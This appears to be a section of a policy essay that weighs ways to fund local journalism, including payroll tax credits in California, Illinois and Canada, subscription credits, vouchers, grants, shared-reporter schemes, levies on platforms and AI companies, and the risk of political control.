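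The California Department of Finance's *Department of Finance Bill Analysis* (2026) opposed the state's credit, predicting that it would mainly subsidise existing jobs. For example, an employer that had just laid off two of its six journalists would still receive a credit for the other four. However, that employer's credit would fall by $35,000 a year, from $115,000 for six journalists to $80,000 for four. The department does not estimate how many jobs would exist without the credit.

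Canada has had its tax credit longest, but the Parliamentary Budget Officer's *Supporting Journalists and News Organizations* (2024) projects the credit's cost without modelling any change in hiring. Illinois may offer a way to measure the effect on hiring, since it awards credits first come, first served and some newsrooms applied after the money had run out. Researchers could compare staffing at those newsrooms with staffing at newsrooms that applied just in time, though with only 15 denials this year the result would be imprecise.

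A subsidy for jobs that would have existed anyway can still help a newsroom. One Illinois publisher planned to spend the credit on freelancers, and others planned to spend it on equipment or higher pay. But an owner can also keep the money as profit, because the state doesn't restrict how recipients use it.

### Credits for subscribers and advertisers, and vouchers

Governments can also help the people who pay newspapers. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the tax law* (2025) proposes tax credits for subscribing to local newspapers and advertising in local media, in addition to payroll credits. The original federal bill included similar credits.

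These credits let readers and businesses decide which outlets benefit, but most of the money may go to people who already subscribe. The example print weekly has 3,000 subscribers at $44 a year. If the state refunded half of that and 415 more people signed up, the paper would gain $18,260 and the state would spend $75,130, or more than $4 for each new dollar. Subscriptions would have to double before the state spent only a dollar for each dollar gained. A credit for advertisers may likewise go mostly to businesses that already buy ads, and unless eligibility depends on who does the reporting, it could also pay for ads on AI-written sites.

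Vouchers would give every adult, including people who can't afford a subscription, the same amount of public money to assign to a news outlet. In 2010 the media critics Robert McChesney and John Nichols proposed giving each American adult $200 a year to donate to nonprofit news, which would cost more than $50 billion a year if everyone took part. No large programme has tested vouchers for news.

Since 2017, Seattle has given residents vouchers to donate to political campaigns, and fewer than one in ten use them. If 8% of the fire station town's 23,000 adults each assigned a $50 news voucher, the program would raise $92,000, nearly enough to employ one reporter. Low participation would also make vouchers easier to exploit, since an operator with a convincing local name might need only a few hundred supporters to make a profit.

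### Grants, shared reporters and press support

Some governments give grants through an independent body, which can judge applications instead of applying a formula. In November 2026 California awarded $18.75 million to 214 newsrooms, an average of about $87,600 each. The James B. McClatchy Foundation ran the selection, and more than 60% of the recipients had fewer than ten staff (Newsroom America's *Newsom Applauds $18.75 Million for 214 California Newsrooms* (2026)). In 2018 New Jersey created a permanent grant-making body, the Civic Information Consortium, which public universities help govern. Grants can reach places where no outlet has a payroll to subsidise, but they take longer to award and recipients can't count on renewal.

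Canada's Local Journalism Initiative pays for reporters in underserved communities. Canadian Heritage's *Question Period Note* (2026) puts its budget at C$19.6 million a year and reports that it supported an average of 470 journalists a year between 2019 and 2024. That is about C$41,700 per journalist, although the budget and the headcount cover different years. The tax credit costs C$23,700 per journalist, so it adds reporters more cheaply than the initiative only if more than 57% of the jobs it supports wouldn't exist without it. This assumes that none of the initiative's reporters would have been hired without it, which is plausible in places that publishers had stopped covering. The 2026 budget would make the initiative permanent and eventually fund it at C$41 million a year.

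Britain's public broadcaster, the BBC, has a similar scheme. It spends up to £8 million a year, or about £48,500 per reporter, on 165 reporters who work for local news companies and cover councils. The BBC and other partner outlets can all use their stories. When the public pays for the original reporting, free copying does less harm and helps the story reach more people. But the largest newspaper groups won most of the original contracts, and a publisher could use a BBC-funded reporter to replace one it already employed.

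Some European countries subsidise newspapers. Norway and Sweden began paying production support around 1970, partly to keep a city's second newspaper in business. Denmark reimburses part of a newspaper's editorial spending, which is closer to a payroll credit. France charges newspapers a value-added tax of only 2.1% and gives extra aid to those with little advertising. A tax cut based on sales rewards a newspaper for selling copies, regardless of how much it spends on reporting. Washington State's ten-year tax waiver for publishers has the same weakness.

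Philanthropy can pay for reporting without involving politicians. Press Forward, a group of US foundations, promised in 2023 to give local news more than $500 million over five years. If spread evenly and spent entirely on reporters, the money would employ about 1,070 people. Foundations can change their priorities, and their money tends to go to newsrooms with time to apply for it.

### One reporter for each news desert

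Putting one reporter in each of the 238 US news deserts, at $93,300 per reporter, would cost $22.2 million a year, about a quarter of the $92 million that Rebuild Local News expects public policy to generate for community news in 2026. Including the 250 counties that Medill Local News Initiative (2025) rated at high risk would bring the total to about $45.5 million, or slightly less because some of those counties have since become deserts. Adding a reporter in each of the roughly 1,500 counties with a single news source would cost $140 million a year.

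A payroll credit couldn't do this, because a news desert has no outlet to claim it. Someone would have to employ the reporters, edit their work and get it to residents, as Canada's initiative does through nonprofit organisations. One reporter would also not be enough everywhere. The United States has 7.8 local journalists for every 100,000 residents, according to Rebuild Local News' *California Legislature Passes Nation’s Largest Proposed Investment in Community News*, so one reporter would fall short of that average in any county with more than about 13,000 people. She might cover most council meetings using transcripts, but she would have little time for records requests. Two reporters in each desert would cost $44.4 million.

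### Who pays

General taxes spread the cost widely, which suits a service that benefits people whether or not they read it. California instead pays for its credit by limiting the tax deductions that public companies can take for executives' pay above $1 million. The Franchise Tax Board expects this to raise $57 million in 2027, compared with $40 million for the credit. The burden falls on those companies' shareholders, and perhaps on their executives. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups opposed the bill.

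A levy on digital advertising would take money from the companies that drew advertisers away from newspapers. A 2024 California bill would have charged the largest platforms 7.25% of the revenue they earned from users' data and given news employers a credit, but it failed. Platforms can also pass part of the cost on to advertisers, as Google did when Canada introduced a tax on digital services and it added a 2.5% fee to ads shown there. Higher prices for Google's ads might send some advertising back to newspapers. Canada abandoned the tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

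A levy on AI companies would meet Pearce's objection that subsidies help companies that use reporting for free. Unlike a licence fee, it wouldn't require anyone to trace which article supplied an answer, and a company couldn't avoid it by dropping news. But competing AI companies would probably pass much of it on to customers, including programmers and students who never ask about the news. In the United States, such a levy remains an idea. Radsch and Longman note that no federal proposal to help journalism against AI has taken effect.

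### Political control

A government that pays for reporting can threaten to withdraw the money. Congress had long approved public broadcasting's funding two years ahead, partly to protect stations from political pressure. But in July 2025 it took back money it had already approved, two months after President Trump accused NPR and PBS of bias and ordered an end to their federal funding. The Public Media Bridge Fund now makes grants to help stations survive without that money (Editor and Publisher's *Public Media Bridge Fund launches new grant program* (2026)).

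Supporters of payroll credits reply that a formula leaves officials little to decide. Rebuild Local News found no allegations that Illinois officials had favoured particular outlets in the first year, but this is mild evidence, especially because the group supported the law. A formula also can't stop legislators from ending a credit for everyone. New York's expires at the end of 2027, and Canada's 35% rate has needed renewal. One Illinois recipient expected the credit to provide about 15% of its income, making it the outlet's second-largest source. Losing it would hurt that outlet three times as much as losing search visits hurts the example weekly.

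Grants and government advertising carry more risk because someone chooses who gets them. California reduces that risk by using a foundation, but Governor Gavin Newsom attacked President Trump when announcing the 2026 grants, which may make recipients look partisan to some readers.

### Chains, small outlets and the definition of a journalist

Large employers collect the most from an uncapped credit, as Paul Deegan, head of the publishers' group News Media Canada, acknowledged to Scire. The extension to broadcasters will help companies as large as Bell and Rogers. In Canadaland's *Is the Carney Government Saving Journalism, or Just the Corporations Behind It?* (2026), Peter Menzies, a former newspaper publisher and broadcasting regulator, compares making the credit permanent to leaving duct tape on a broken car.

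Illinois caps what each company can claim, and multi-state chains received only 16% of the money in the first year. But a newsroom with twelve reporters at the $150,000 cap receives the same amount if it cuts two of them. Thirteen recipients reached a cap and collected $2.25 million, more than half of the total, so much of the money gave employers little or no reason to avoid cutting a few reporters. Lost visits are also likely to lead to job cuts first at these larger newsrooms. California avoids this problem by paying a lower rate after the fifth journalist, but it sends more money to chains.

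Caps and wage tests also don't bind a company to its promises. One Illinois company that received $150,000 later sold eight papers to an out-of-state company with a history of layoffs.

Any credit needs a definition of who counts as a journalist, and strict definitions exclude real reporters. Canada requires two journalists who are independent of the owner, which excludes couples who run a paper together. Illinois pays only for employees on a payroll, so one publisher reorganised the business to pay themself a wage. It also requires digital outlets to publish at least weekly. An AI-written site could easily do that, but a newsroom that produces a dozen long investigations a year would not qualify. A test based on the wages an outlet pays for finding new facts would work better, though officials would have to examine more of what reporters do.

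### Whether the public wants to pay

Only 15% of US adults told the Pew Research Center in 2024 that they had paid for local news in the past year. That share is a poor measure of what reporting is worth, because people can learn the facts free from a neighbour or a chatbot, but critics can use it to argue that taxpayers shouldn't pay for news that most readers don't buy. The subsidies would cost little per person. California's credit would cost about $1 a year for each resident, and putting a reporter in every news desert would cost each American less than 7 cents.

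A low price doesn't prove that a subsidy is worthwhile. Surveys of how much people value a reporter's work are of limited help, because people who expect others to fund the reporter have a reason to understate that value.
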